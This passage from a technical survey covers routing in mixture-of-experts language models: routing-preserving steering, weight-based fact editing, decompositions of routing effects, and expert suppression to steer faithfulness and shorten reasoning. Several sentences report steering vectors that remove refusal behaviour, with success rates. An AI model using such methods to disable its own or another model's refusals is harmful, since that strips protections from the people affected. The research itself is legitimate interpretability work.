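Steering does not always need this protection. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that ordinary steering vectors changed refusal behaviour effectively in three models, including Mixtral, while routing was free to change. Zhang and colleagues' low figure of 9.5% may therefore depend on their choice of vectors, steering strength or layers. In their main experiments, they edited 20 of Mixtral's 32 layers, so routing could drift at many points.

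### Removing the part of an edit that the router can read

RARE removes the visible part of a steering vector before adding it. Zhang and colleagues justify this partly by their finding that a request's routing depends more on its content than on whether the model refuses. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of W, the edited hidden state is

$$h'=h+\Pi^{\perp}u,\qquad \Pi^{\perp}=I-QQ^{\top},\qquad W\Pi^{\perp}u=0 .$$

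Π⊥ keeps the part of a vector that does not affect this router's scores, unlike the Π in Wang and colleagues' bound. Under router 1, a steering vector of (1, 0) splits into a visible part (0.2, 0.4) and a blind part (0.8, −0.4). Adding only the blind part to (1, 1) gives (1.8, 0.6), and the scores are still 3.0, 1.5 and −1.5.

This protects expert choice only at the edited layer. The experts and later attention layers transform the edited vector, and the result can affect the next router. The probes by Ye and colleagues suggest why, since the blind part at one layer best predicted the expert choice at the next.

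RARE therefore adds a correction at selected later layers. It first runs the model without the edit and stores the hidden state h⁰ that each protected router receives. In the edited run, it replaces the new hidden state h′ with

$$\tilde h=h^{0}+\Pi^{\perp}(h'-h^{0}).$$

The visible part now comes from the unedited run and the blind part from the edited one, so the scores match the original scores except for rounding. For example, if h⁰ is (1, 1) and h′ is (2, 1.5), the corrected state is (1.6, 0.7), which again gives A a score of 3.0. This requires running the model a second time over the same text.

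Zhang and colleagues checked the method on Mixtral by measuring the cosine distance between the router scores with and without steering. In the last 16 layers, the distance was between 0.038 and 0.119 with an ordinary steering vector. With the projection and correction, it was below 0.00001 in most of those layers and never above 0.004. Zhang and colleagues do not convert these distances into the share of experts that changed, which would be easier to interpret.

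#### Results on truthfulness and facts

The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues built the vectors from 200 questions and tested them on another 200, counting how often the model assigned the highest likelihood to the truthful answer.

The fact-editing tests used 200 records from CounterFact, a collection of false statements for testing whether an edit works. One record changes the owner of Bing Videos from Microsoft to Google. The edit succeeds if the model then assigns Google a higher probability than Microsoft. The model should still associate OneDrive with Microsoft, because the edit should leave neighbouring facts unchanged.

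The table gives averages over six models. RepE is an earlier steering method that does not protect routing. The three versions of RARE differ only in how they build the vector. LDA gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same kind vary a lot, and AffineGaussian adjusts for differences in how the two sets of examples vary.

| Method | Truthful answer preferred | New fact preferred | Neighbouring fact kept |
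|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| RARE, difference of averages | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| RARE, LDA | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
| RARE, AffineGaussian | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

Truthfulness improved in every model with the AffineGaussian vector, by 12.5 to 23.5 points. With a vector built from a simple difference of averages, the average gain was only 5.5 points, so most of the improvement depends on how the vector is built. Neither test includes the same vector without the projection, so they can't show how much protecting the routing contributed.

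That comparison exists only for steering models away from refusal, where the projection and correction raised the average success rate from 14.6% to 53.3%. Both versions used the same steering strength, which may not have been best for the unprotected vector. Even with protected routing, steering reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 77.8% to 67.8%, so stable expert selection does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities.

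The results for facts show this more clearly. After an edit with the AffineGaussian vector, the models kept the neighbouring fact only 22.9% of the time. A fixed vector that makes "Google" more likely after "Bing Videos" will often do the same after "OneDrive", even if the model keeps its original experts, because the vector is not specific to one subject.

Forcing the model to reuse recorded experts still lets them process the whole steering vector, whereas projection removes the part the router can detect from their input too. If that part contributes to the intended behaviour, the projected vector will be weaker. A tester could separate the effect of changed routing from the effect of removing that part by running the same vector with free routing, with recorded experts and with projection, choosing the best strength for each on separate data.

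### Editing facts in the experts' weights

*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits facts by changing the experts' weights instead of adding a vector to the hidden state. Each expert's last matrix turns an internal vector, called a key, into the expert's output. The method changes this matrix so that the key produced by a phrase such as "Bing Videos is owned by" gives a new output.

The edit can also change the expert's output for unrelated text, which then alters the hidden states that later routers receive. MoEEdit limits this with a different null space from RARE's. For each expert, Gu and colleagues collect keys from text that the edit should not affect, using 100,000 samples. They identify the directions in which these keys have almost no variation and let the weight change respond only to those. If Pₙ is the projection onto these directions for expert n, and k is a key from the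 protected text, the change satisfies

$$\Delta_n=\hat\Delta_nP_n,\qquad \Delta_n k=\hat\Delta_nP_nk\approx0 .$$

For example, if all protected keys were multiples of (1, 0), the effect of the change could depend only on a key's second number. The expert would give its old output on protected text, so later routers would receive their old inputs. The output for the edited fact is supposed to change, and the method does not directly prevent later routing from changing with it.

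Solving for every expert at once would require very large matrices, because several experts contribute to each output. Gu and colleagues instead update one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeat the cycle a few times.

They made 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50. The table compares MoEEdit with fine-tuning and UnKE, an editor designed for dense models.

| Model and method | New fact preferred | Preferred in paraphrases too | Neighbouring facts kept |
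|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no edit | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, UnKE | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no edit | 11.8% | 14.7% | 84.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning | 83.4% | 58.4% | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MoEEdit | 95.9% | 44.1% | 81.1% |

MoEEdit kept nearly all neighbouring facts in both models, unlike RARE, probably because its weight change responds to the key for a particular subject. Its edits carried over well to paraphrases in Qwen3 but less than half the time in gpt-oss-20b, where plain fine-tuning did better.

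#### How far the edits moved routing

Gu and colleagues measured routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B as the Jaccard similarity between the expert sets before and after the 1,000 edits. These are the results on the edited facts:

| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| UnKE | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
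| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MoEEdit | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A similarity of 0.88 means that about 7.5 of the eight experts stay the same, compared with about 6.8 at 0.73 and 3.4 at 0.27. The projection therefore prevents a substantial share of the remaining changes. But MoEEdit was well ahead of the other methods even without the projection, so much of its stability comes from other parts of the method.

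On facts that the edits should have left alone, the similarity was almost the same, at 0.87 to 0.90. It would be 1 if the projection worked perfectly on those facts. They may have keys that the 100,000 samples did not cover, and rounding may account for some of the difference. Running the unedited model twice would show how much of the difference comes from rounding.

These results also don't show that stable routing makes the edits more accurate, because Gu and colleagues report routing measures but not editing scores for the version without projection. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) uses the same routing measure for another editor and reports similarities of 0.60 to 0.74 for edited facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are lower than MoEEdit's similarities but higher than those of UnKE and the three forms of fine-tuning.

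For developers who retrain a whole model, *Router Prior Bias* (2026) describes a softer constraint. A frozen copy of the original router supplies the average probability of each expert over a stretch of text. During training, the method adds the logarithms of these probabilities to the current router's scores as a bias. It first limits extreme values and subtracts the average over experts, so that the bias doesn't shift all scores equally. The bias encourages the model to keep using its original experts but still lets it choose others. The method removes the bias before evaluation, so any stability measured then comes from the trained model itself.

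## Finding out whether a changed route changes the output

A new prompt changes a layer's output in two ways. The router gives the experts different weights, and the experts receive a different hidden state. Caruzzo and colleagues separate these effects algebraically and test how much each contributes to the model's predictions.

### Separating the route from the content

They run one model on the same question twice, without and then with a worked demonstration in the prompt. For a token that appears in both runs, let gᵢ be the old gate weight of expert i, g′ᵢ the new one, and h and h′ the old and new hidden states. An unselected expert has a weight of zero. The combined output of the routed experts changes by

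$$\sum_i g'_iE_i(h')-\sum_i g_iE_i(h)=\underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i-g_i)\,E_i(h)}_{A}+\underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,\bigl(E_i(h')-E_i(h)\bigr)}_{B}.$$

Term A is the effect of the new gate weights on the old content, and term B is the effect of the new content under the new gate weights. Term A covers swapped experts as well as changed weights, so to calculate it a tester has to run the newly selected experts on the old hidden state, which the model never does.

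Suppose a layer has two experts that each return a single number. The gate weights go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), and the experts' outputs go from (2, 0) to (3, 1). Then

$$A=(0.5-0.8)\times 2+(0.5-0.2)\times 0=-0.6,$$
$$B=0.5\times(3-2)+0.5\times(1-0)=1.0.$$

The layer's output rises by 0.4, from 1.6 to 2.0. The terms partly cancel, so each is larger than the total, and a routing change can have a large effect even when the output changes little.

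The split could also be made by applying the change in gate weights to the new outputs. In this example A would still be −0.6, because both experts' outputs rose by the same amount. If the second expert's new output were 3 instead of 1, A would be −0.6 by the first method and 0 by the second. In real models, the two versions of A had nearly the same length, with a median ratio of 0.96 to 0.99. But the difference between the two vectors was typically 36% to 65% as long as A, so findings about A's direction apply only to the version tested.

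### How much of the change reaches later layers

Caruzzo and colleagues measured A on 200 medical questions from PubMedQA and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared its length with the lengths of the block's whole output, including any shared experts, and of the residual stream entering the block. Each cell below gives the medical result first.

| Model | A as a share of block output | Block output relative to residual stream | A relative to residual stream |
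|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.3%, 13.9% | 17.4%, 17.8% | 1.9%, 2.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.4%, 11.0% | 27.1%, 28.3% | 2.2%, 2.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 10.6%, 11.0% | 24.6%, 26.2% | 2.3%, 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0%, 10.2% | 35.6%, 36.4% | 2.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8.5%, 10.2% | 46.4%, 50.0% | 3.6%, 4.8% |
| Gravity-16B-A3B | 9.8%, 10.8% | 47.0%, 51.1% | 4.4%, 5.3% |
| OLMoE | 12.4%, 12.2% | 48.1%, 51.5% | 5.6%, 6.1% |

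A is 8.5% to 13.9% of the block's output but only 1.9% to 6.1% of the residual stream, because the block adds its output to a much longer vector. Of the models, Qwen3 has the largest A relative to block output but the smallest relative to the stream. Ranking models by how much their routing changes would therefore be a poor guide to how much of that change reaches later layers. B was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as A across the models.

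Other models fall outside these ranges. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, A was 18.8% to 20.0% of block output, but only 3.0% of the residual stream. In Beyonder-4x7B, which combines four experts derived from one dense model, A was 1.1% to 1.4% of block output. Its gate weights changed by a typical amount, so A is probably small because the four experts return similar outputs.

### The effect on predicted tokens

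A short vector can still change the output if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Caruzzo and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They added the recorded A to every mixture-of-experts block in the run without the demonstration and counted how often the most probable token changed.

Adding A changed 3.1% to 4.0% of greedy tokens. This was 40% to 45% of the demonstration's effect, so the demonstration must have changed roughly 7% to 10% of tokens. Random vectors of the same length as A reproduced 58% to 74% of A's effect, so much of that effect seems to come from A's length rather than its direction.

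B's direction matters far more than A's. At its own length, B had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of a random vector, compared with 1.54 to 2.05 times for A. (The flip rates above imply 1.35 to 1.72 for A, so this comparison probably uses a different measure of the output.) The demonstration works mainly by changing the experts' input, and less by changing which experts are selected.

Changing 3% or 4% of greedy tokens is not negligible in a long answer. If each token had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 3% of 100-token passages would stay the same. A changed passage may still contain an equally good answer, but the experiment did not score answers.

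The split also works layer by layer, so A leaves out some of the effect of routing on the whole model. If new experts in layer 5 change the hidden state that layer 6 receives, the difference is treated as new content at layer 6 and included in B. Adding the recorded terms at every layer does not fully solve this, because the first term changes the hidden state and the later terms no longer match it.

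A tester could measure the whole effect of the changed route by keeping the demonstration in the prompt but forcing the question's tokens to use the experts and gate weights recorded without it. The difference in output from an ordinary run with the demonstration would include any routing effects that pass through later layers.

### Shared experts keep routes more stable

Shared experts add to the block's output, which makes A a smaller share of it, and they also reduce A itself. Caruzzo and colleagues multiplied the shared experts' output by factors from 1 down to 0 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gravity-16B-A3B, then measured A again on the medical questions. The ratios here use the residual stream after the block.

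| Shared output kept | DeepSeek: A relative to stream | DeepSeek: length of A | Gravity: A relative to stream | Gravity: length of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.45% | 1.00 | 4.03% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.15% | 1.21 | 5.22% | 1.17 |
| 0% | 3.95% | 1.57 | 7.69% | 1.69 |

Without the shared output, A grew by more than half because the demonstration changed the routing more. If removing the shared output had only shortened the residual stream, the ratios would have stayed near 2.5% and 4.1%.

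The shared output helps partly because of its size, regardless of its content. When Caruzzo and colleagues replaced its content but kept its size, A was 0.96 times its original length in DeepSeek and 1.23 times in Gravity under the largest disturbances. Removing the output under comparable disturbances gave ratios of 1.55 and 1.48. This may be because models normalise the hidden state before routing. A large component that is the same in both runs makes the normalised states more alike, so the router scores differ less.

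The partial reductions are better evidence than complete removal, because complete removal can badly damage a model, as the DeepSeekMoE experiment with a disabled shared expert showed. The pattern may not hold in all models. In a third model, Moonlight-16B-A3B, A increased from 2.4% to 8.2% of the residual stream as the shared output fell to a quarter, then dropped to 5.2% when the shared output was removed. Caruzzo and colleagues excluded this model under a rule they had set in advance.

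### Replacing most of the experts

Much larger routing changes can ruin a model's predictions. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) changed how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B picks its experts in all 40 layers. They always ran eight of the 256 routed experts, so computation stayed the same. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss and rises as predictions get worse.

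| How the layer chooses experts | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Perplexity, Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Top eight, usual weights | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Top eight, equal weights | 9.95 (+49.7%) | 3.11 (+20%) |
| Eight sampled from the router's distribution | 27.22 (+310%) | 6.09 (+135%) |
| Eight chosen uniformly at random | 117.39 (+1,667%) | 18.69 (+623%) |

The order was the same in Gemma-4-26B-A4B, where the increases on Wikipedia text were 34%, 218% and 2,436%.

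The router's distribution is very flat. Its top eight experts hold only 18.2% of the probability between them, so a sample of eight contains only one or two of them on average. A uniform choice of eight includes one of them about one time in four. Both methods therefore replace most of the experts in every layer for every token. The large difference between the two methods' results shows that the router's lower-ranked candidates are much better than arbitrary experts.

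Losing some of the usual experts can be much less harmful. Chen and Yao also kept each token's top four experts and dropped the other four. When they rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 81.65% to 77.0%. They then made the weights smaller by instead dividing the four experts' probabilities by the total for the top 16. Accuracy recovered to 81.3%, statistically indistinguishable from the original, so most of the loss had come from making the four remaining outputs too strong.

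Whether to rescale the routing weights when using fewer experts depends on how the model was trained. For OLMoE, which does not rescale them, *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports that using four experts instead of eight raised perplexity from 10.89 to 15.28 without rescaling and to 27,852 with it. If a model collapses when forced to use fewer experts, the cause may be the weighting rather than the missing experts, so researchers should check the weighting first.

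The same paper disabled half of the experts in Granite-3B. Choosing them by their activations gave a perplexity of 113, while three random choices gave perplexities between 11,428 and 93,759. Each choice disabled the same number of experts, so counting changed experts would not distinguish these cases.

### Why uncertain tokens respond most

The counterfactual test by Yoon and colleagues changes only one layer's experts for one token at a time. They made 32 alternative routes for each token by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and keeping the new top k.

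They grouped tokens by the average probability that these routes gave the correct next token. Confident tokens averaged above 90%, fragile tokens 50% or less, and ambiguous tokens fell in between. The table shows how many percentage points the best route added to the standard route's probability.

| Model and layer | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, first layer | 0.3 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
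| Qwen3-30B-A3B, middle layer | 0.4 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last layer | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, last layer | 0.4 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, last layer | 0.3 | 8.7 | 24.9 |
| OLMoE, last layer | 0.1 | 2.9 | 20.8 |

Part of the explanation is how models turn scores into probabilities. If p is a token's probability, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 40% to 64%, but raises a probability of 99.6% only to 99.85%.

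Converting the averages for Qwen3's last layer to log-odds gives a gain of 0.83 for fragile tokens, 0.82 for ambiguous ones and about 0.7 for confident ones. The calculation is rough because it uses averages instead of individual tokens, and rounding alone would allow anything from 0.3 to 1.1 for the confident group. Still, it suggests that the best route improves the model's scores by a similar amount in all three groups but has a visible effect only where the model is unsure.

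Direct measurements of log-odds fit this explanation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that two engines gave the same tokens in Qwen1.5-MoE. The typical log-odds difference varied by less than a factor of two between tokens with a probability near one and tokens with a probability of about one third. However, these differences came from rounding and the routing changes it caused, not from deliberately chosen routes.

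On fragile tokens in Qwen3's last layer, the standard route was the best of the 33 routes only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. But it was in the top ten 37% of the time, slightly above the 30% expected by chance. The standard route is closer to average than to bad on these tokens, and some of its variations happen to do much better.

Finding those better routes is harder without knowing the correct next token. When Yoon and colleagues trained only Qwen3's last router to prefer them, the model solved a slightly larger share of competition problems within a given number of attempts. However, on the original model's solutions, the average probability of the correct next token in the fragile group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. *Routing by Analogy* (2026), which uses retrieved examples to reassign OLMoE's experts, likewise improved results most on inputs that were hard for the model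 to predict.

### How far the findings are compatible

A small change in routing can have little effect on the output. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same Qwen3.6 model as Chen and Yao. They replaced one of the eight selected experts in one to three layers, only for the last token of a multiple-choice question, with one of the 16 highest-scoring unselected experts. The difference between the scores of the correct answer and its strongest rival moved by an average of 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the question set. If the two answers had been equally likely, a shift of 0.12 would have raised one of them from 50% to 53%. In Gemma 4, the average shift was 0.23 to 0.30.

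Replacing an expert often changed later selections too. When Xu and colleagues edited two or three layers of Qwen3.6, the selected experts also changed in at least one other layer in 91.5% of cases. When they repeated the test with those later selections fixed, the effect was still 91% as large on average. But individual effects differed between the two versions by an average of 0.058, more than half the average effect of 0.108. Later routing changes therefore altered the results of many individual edits but did not make the effects much larger on average.

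| Change to routing | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one of eight experts | One to three layers, last token | Answer scores move by about 0.1 |
| Choose the best of 33 routes | One layer, one token | Probability rises by 0.2 to 20.4 points in Qwen3's last layer |
| Add the routing effect of a demonstration | Every layer | 3.1% to 4.0% of greedy tokens change |
| Drop the lower four of eight experts and correct the weights | Every layer and token | MMLU accuracy falls by 0.35 points |
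| Sample eight experts | Every layer and token | Perplexity rises by 310% |
| Choose eight experts at random | Every layer and token | Perplexity rises by 1,667% |

These results appear compatible after accounting for the number of layers, the size of the change in each layer and the model's confidence. This is an inference, because no experiment varied all three.

By a rough estimate, sampling disturbs each layer nearly ten times as much as the routing effect of a demonstration does. Suppose a layer's eight experts have equal weights and return perpendicular vectors of equal length. Replacing n of them with unrelated experts then changes the routed output by √(n/4) times its own length. Sampling replaces six or seven of the eight, which gives about 1.2 to 1.3. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, A was only 0.13 to 0.14 times the length of the block's output. Real experts have unequal weights and somewhat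 related outputs, so the true ratio could be quite different.

The number of affected layers also seems to matter. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the two engines used different experts in an average of 3.7 of 24 layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that 4.5% of the log-probabilities they compared differed by more than 0.5 when the engines used the same experts in every layer, compared with 18.5% when the experts differed in at least seven layers. This correlation doesn't prove that each extra layer adds to the error, because tokens whose experts differ in many layers may be unstable for other reasons.

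Experiments with added noise support the same reading. In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. As the noise increased, more of the selected experts changed and the next-token predictions moved further from the original ones. Unrestricted noise often reduced accuracy more than raising the sampling temperature did for a similar gain in variety. Keeping the highest-ranked experts fixed reduced this loss of accuracy.

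The number of layers or experts changed is not enough to predict the effect on the output. Adding A disturbs every layer but changes few greedy tokens, and dropping half the experts in every layer can leave accuracy almost intact. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result, in which reweighting changed nearly every expert set in a few layers but left stereotype preference unchanged.

A direct test would use one model and a fixed text. The tester would replace one, two, four or eight experts in one, four or all layers, first with the next-ranked experts and then with random ones. For each combination, the tester would record the length of the change in each layer's output and the shift in the next token's log-odds, separating tokens predicted with high confidence from those predicted with low confidence. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length in place of the output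 changes would show how much of the effect depends on which experts the layer used.

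## Steering a model by promoting or suppressing selected experts

If some experts contribute more to one behaviour than to others, using them more or less often should change that behaviour. Researchers have tried this on trained models to make answers follow a supplied document, shorten reasoning, raise scores in a subject or reduce stereotypes. The reported effects range from large to none, and differences in test methods may explain some of the variation.

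Most attempts follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest, and log the selected experts.
2. Score each expert by how much more often the router selects it for one half of the pairs than for the other.
3. Change the router scores of the experts with the largest differences while the model runs.
4. Measure the behaviour on new inputs, along with a general ability that should stay the same.

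### Keeping answers faithful to a document

A model that receives a document can still answer from what it learned in training. When a document stated that Google developed the iPod, Qwen3-30B-A3B still answered "Apple". Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues got the same model to answer "Google" with SteerMoE, a method they describe in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2025; ICLR 2026). They count that answer as faithful because it follows the document, even though the document is wrong.

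To find the relevant experts, they used SQuAD, a collection of questions paired with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. The model read each question once after its passage and once alone. They compared expert use only on the question's tokens. If expert i processes Aᵢ of N tokens, its score is the difference between the two rates:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{A_i^{\text{with}}}{N^{\text{with}}}-\frac{A_i^{\text{without}}}{N^{\text{without}}}.$$

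An expert that processes 30% of the tokens with the passage and 10% without it scores 0.20. Fayyaz and colleagues preferred a difference to a ratio because ratios exaggerate rare events. An expert selected 50 times in one condition and once in the other has a ratio of 50, but the difference in rates may be close to zero.

An unrelated passage of the same length would be a useful control, since any added text can change the routing.

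For every token, SteerMoE then raises each promoted expert's score to just above the highest score in its layer and lowers each suppressed expert's score to just below the lowest, by a margin such as 0.01. In the toy layer with scores of 2.00, 1.40, 1.38 and −0.50, promoting D raises its score to 2.01, so the router selects D and A and gives each about half the weight. Suppressing A instead makes the router select B and C, and the output changes from (0.65, 0.71) to about (0, 0.02).

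Fayyaz and colleagues call this soft steering because no single expert gets all the weight, but it still forces the selection. The router always selects a promoted expert, unless a layer has more than k of them, and never selects a suppressed one while at least k unsuppressed experts remain. If the gate weights add up to one, a promoted expert also gets at least 1/k of the total, even for tokens where the router had ranked it last.

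The table shows how many experts they changed to improve faithfulness.

| Model | Routed experts in all layers | Promoted | Suppressed | Share suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,608 | 5 | 100 | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 768 | 10 | 50 | 6.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 10 | 100 | 39.1% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 0 | 50 | 4.9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 512 | 10 | 75 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 0 | 500 | 8.1% |

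The researchers mostly suppressed experts because promoting them damages a model sooner. Qwen3's text became less fluent after far fewer promotions than suppressions. A promoted expert has to process every token, including those it does not suit, whereas a model can use a similar expert in place of a suppressed one.

The steered models were tested on five benchmarks. In three, the documents contain altered facts. In another, the sentence with the answer is missing, and the model should say the question is unanswerable. In the last, several documents contradict each other, and the model should point this out. Steering generally improved faithfulness, by up to 27% (probably percentage points). Accuracy on MCTest, which has multiple-choice questions about short stories, changed little. The paper shows these scores in charts rather than tables, so the gains for individual models are hard to compare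 exactly.

Using SQuAD to find the experts and other benchmarks to test them makes the result more convincing. But Fayyaz and colleagues do not report a run with the same number of randomly chosen experts. Suppressing hundreds of experts might weaken a model's memory of facts, which would also make it rely more on the document. Factual questions without documents would reveal this, unlike MCTest, whose answers are in the supplied stories.

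### Steering how a model reasons

#### Amplifying two experts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts associated with the special token that opens a reasoning model's chain of thought. Their method, RICE, scores the link between a marker m and an expert e by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(m,e)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{p(e\mid m)}{p(e)}}{-\log_2 p(m,e)}.$$

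The score is 1 if the router selects the expert at every marker and nowhere else, and 0 if the expert's selection is unrelated to the marker. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256 experts, an expert selected at every marker but at the average rate elsewhere would score about 0.38 if answers were 9,000 tokens long. RICE subtracts the scores for the closing marker and the word "Alternatively" from the score for the opening marker, to find experts that start a line of reasoning instead of ending or switching it.

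Wang, Chen and colleagues used 30 problems from AIME 2024 to choose the mathematics experts. The opening marker appears once per answer, so the part of the score based on it depends on about 30 tokens.

After the router has selected its experts, RICE multiplies the gate weights of any that are among the two highest-scoring experts. The main experiments use a multiplier of 64 and do not rescale the weights, so an expert with a gate weight of 0.125 would get a weight of 8, even though the weights normally add up to one. This does not change which experts the edited layer selects, but it can change later selections.

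| Model and test | One greedy answer per problem | Average of 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 83.3% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3% → 73.3% | 68.5% → 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% → 86.7% | 84.0% → 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 73.3% | 82.7% → 82.1% |

With 16 samples per problem, the average change across the four rows is only 0.2 points. The gains look much larger with greedy answers, where the model always takes the most probable token, but each test has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that random sampling dilutes the effect of steering. A simpler explanation is that one greedy answer per problem is a noisy measure. Before any steering, Qwen3-235B scored 16 points lower on AIME 2025 with greedy answers than with sampled ones.

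They also chose the settings by trying one to five experts with nine multipliers on AIME 2024 and keeping one of the best combinations, which favours a good result on those problems. With two experts, multipliers of 4, 8 and 16 gave scores of 83.3%, 73.3% and 80.0%, an uneven pattern that also suggests noise. AIME 2025 is a fairer test because they did not use it to choose the settings.

The gain there depended on enlarging the two experts' outputs. When Wang, Chen and colleagues rescaled the weights to add up to one, DeepSeek-R1's greedy score on AIME 2025 stayed at 63.3%. The expert numbers are also worth checking before reproducing the method, because one table lists expert 182 for Qwen3-235B, which has only 128 experts per layer. The experiments used other experts.

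#### Suppressing experts associated with planning

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, tried to shorten reasoning that continues after a model has found the answer. They divided the reasoning into sentences or clauses and had GPT-5.5 label each as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. An expert's score for a behaviour is its selection rate in passages with that label minus its selection rate over the whole dataset.

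Many of the associations between experts and behaviours held across subjects. The comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B and six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten highest-scoring experts in layer 12 were the same in all six datasets. The top-ten sets from two datasets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.511 across all behaviours, compared with 0.202 when the labels were randomly shuffled.

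They steered with SteerMoE's rule, chose the experts using development problems, and tested on different problems. Every configuration they selected suppressed planning experts, sometimes along with experts for other behaviours. Each cell below gives the change in generated tokens, then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | MATH500, competition mathematics | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | AICrypto, cryptography |
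|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −32.2%, 0.0 | −24.9%, +2.2 | −21.2%, −0.5 | −44.9%, +2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −23.1%, +0.6 | −22.0%, +2.1 | −19.8%, −0.3 | −30.0%, +1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −62.4%, +0.4 | −18.6%, 0.0 | −23.9%, +1.5 | −63.3%, +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −33.3%, +1.1 | −30.9%, +3.3 | −37.6%, +0.5 | −56.0%, +0.5 |

The median token saving was 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Random sets of experts of the same size made answers longer in 14 of the 16 cases and often reduced accuracy, so the choice of experts mattered. Asking the models to be concise saved fewer tokens in every case and lowered AIME accuracy in all four, by 1.7 to 7.3 points.

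Suppressing planning experts can shorten a model's output because, once the model has an answer, each round of checking tends to begin with a new plan, such as trying another method. On 100 MATH500 problems, suppressing 200 planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut generated tokens by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts lengthened answers by 5%, and suppressing execution experts lengthened them by 52%. The comparison may be uneven, because in the published example only 100 reflection experts and 30 or 100 execution experts were suppressed.

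The saving came from the part of the answer after the model first reached a solution. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng showed this by splitting each Qwen3.6 answer at that point, typically 8% of the way through. Steering before the split hardly changed the length, and the model reached its first solution in 422 tokens instead of 441. Steering only after the split still produced the full saving.

They also returned to 314 points after the first solution and generated about the next 170 tokens twice from the same random seed, once without steering and once with the planning experts suppressed. Where they could classify the model's next plan, the unsteered model planned to finish 23 times and to try a new approach 23 times. With the experts suppressed, it planned to finish 68 times and to try a new approach 11 times. The model therefore still planned, but more often planned to finish. When they suppressed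 the experts only briefly, the model tended to make the postponed checks afterwards.

This is the best-controlled positive result of its kind. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng note that a single language model produced all the labels, which were not checked against human judgement, and that an association does not show what an expert controls. They also found that promoting experts reduced the computation needed for reasoning but did not reliably improve accuracy.

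### Steering towards a subject

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for experts that specialise in mathematics, biology, physics or chemistry. They first estimated how much each token of a question affects the model's loss and labelled the most influential 15% to 50% as domain-specific. An expert's score is then

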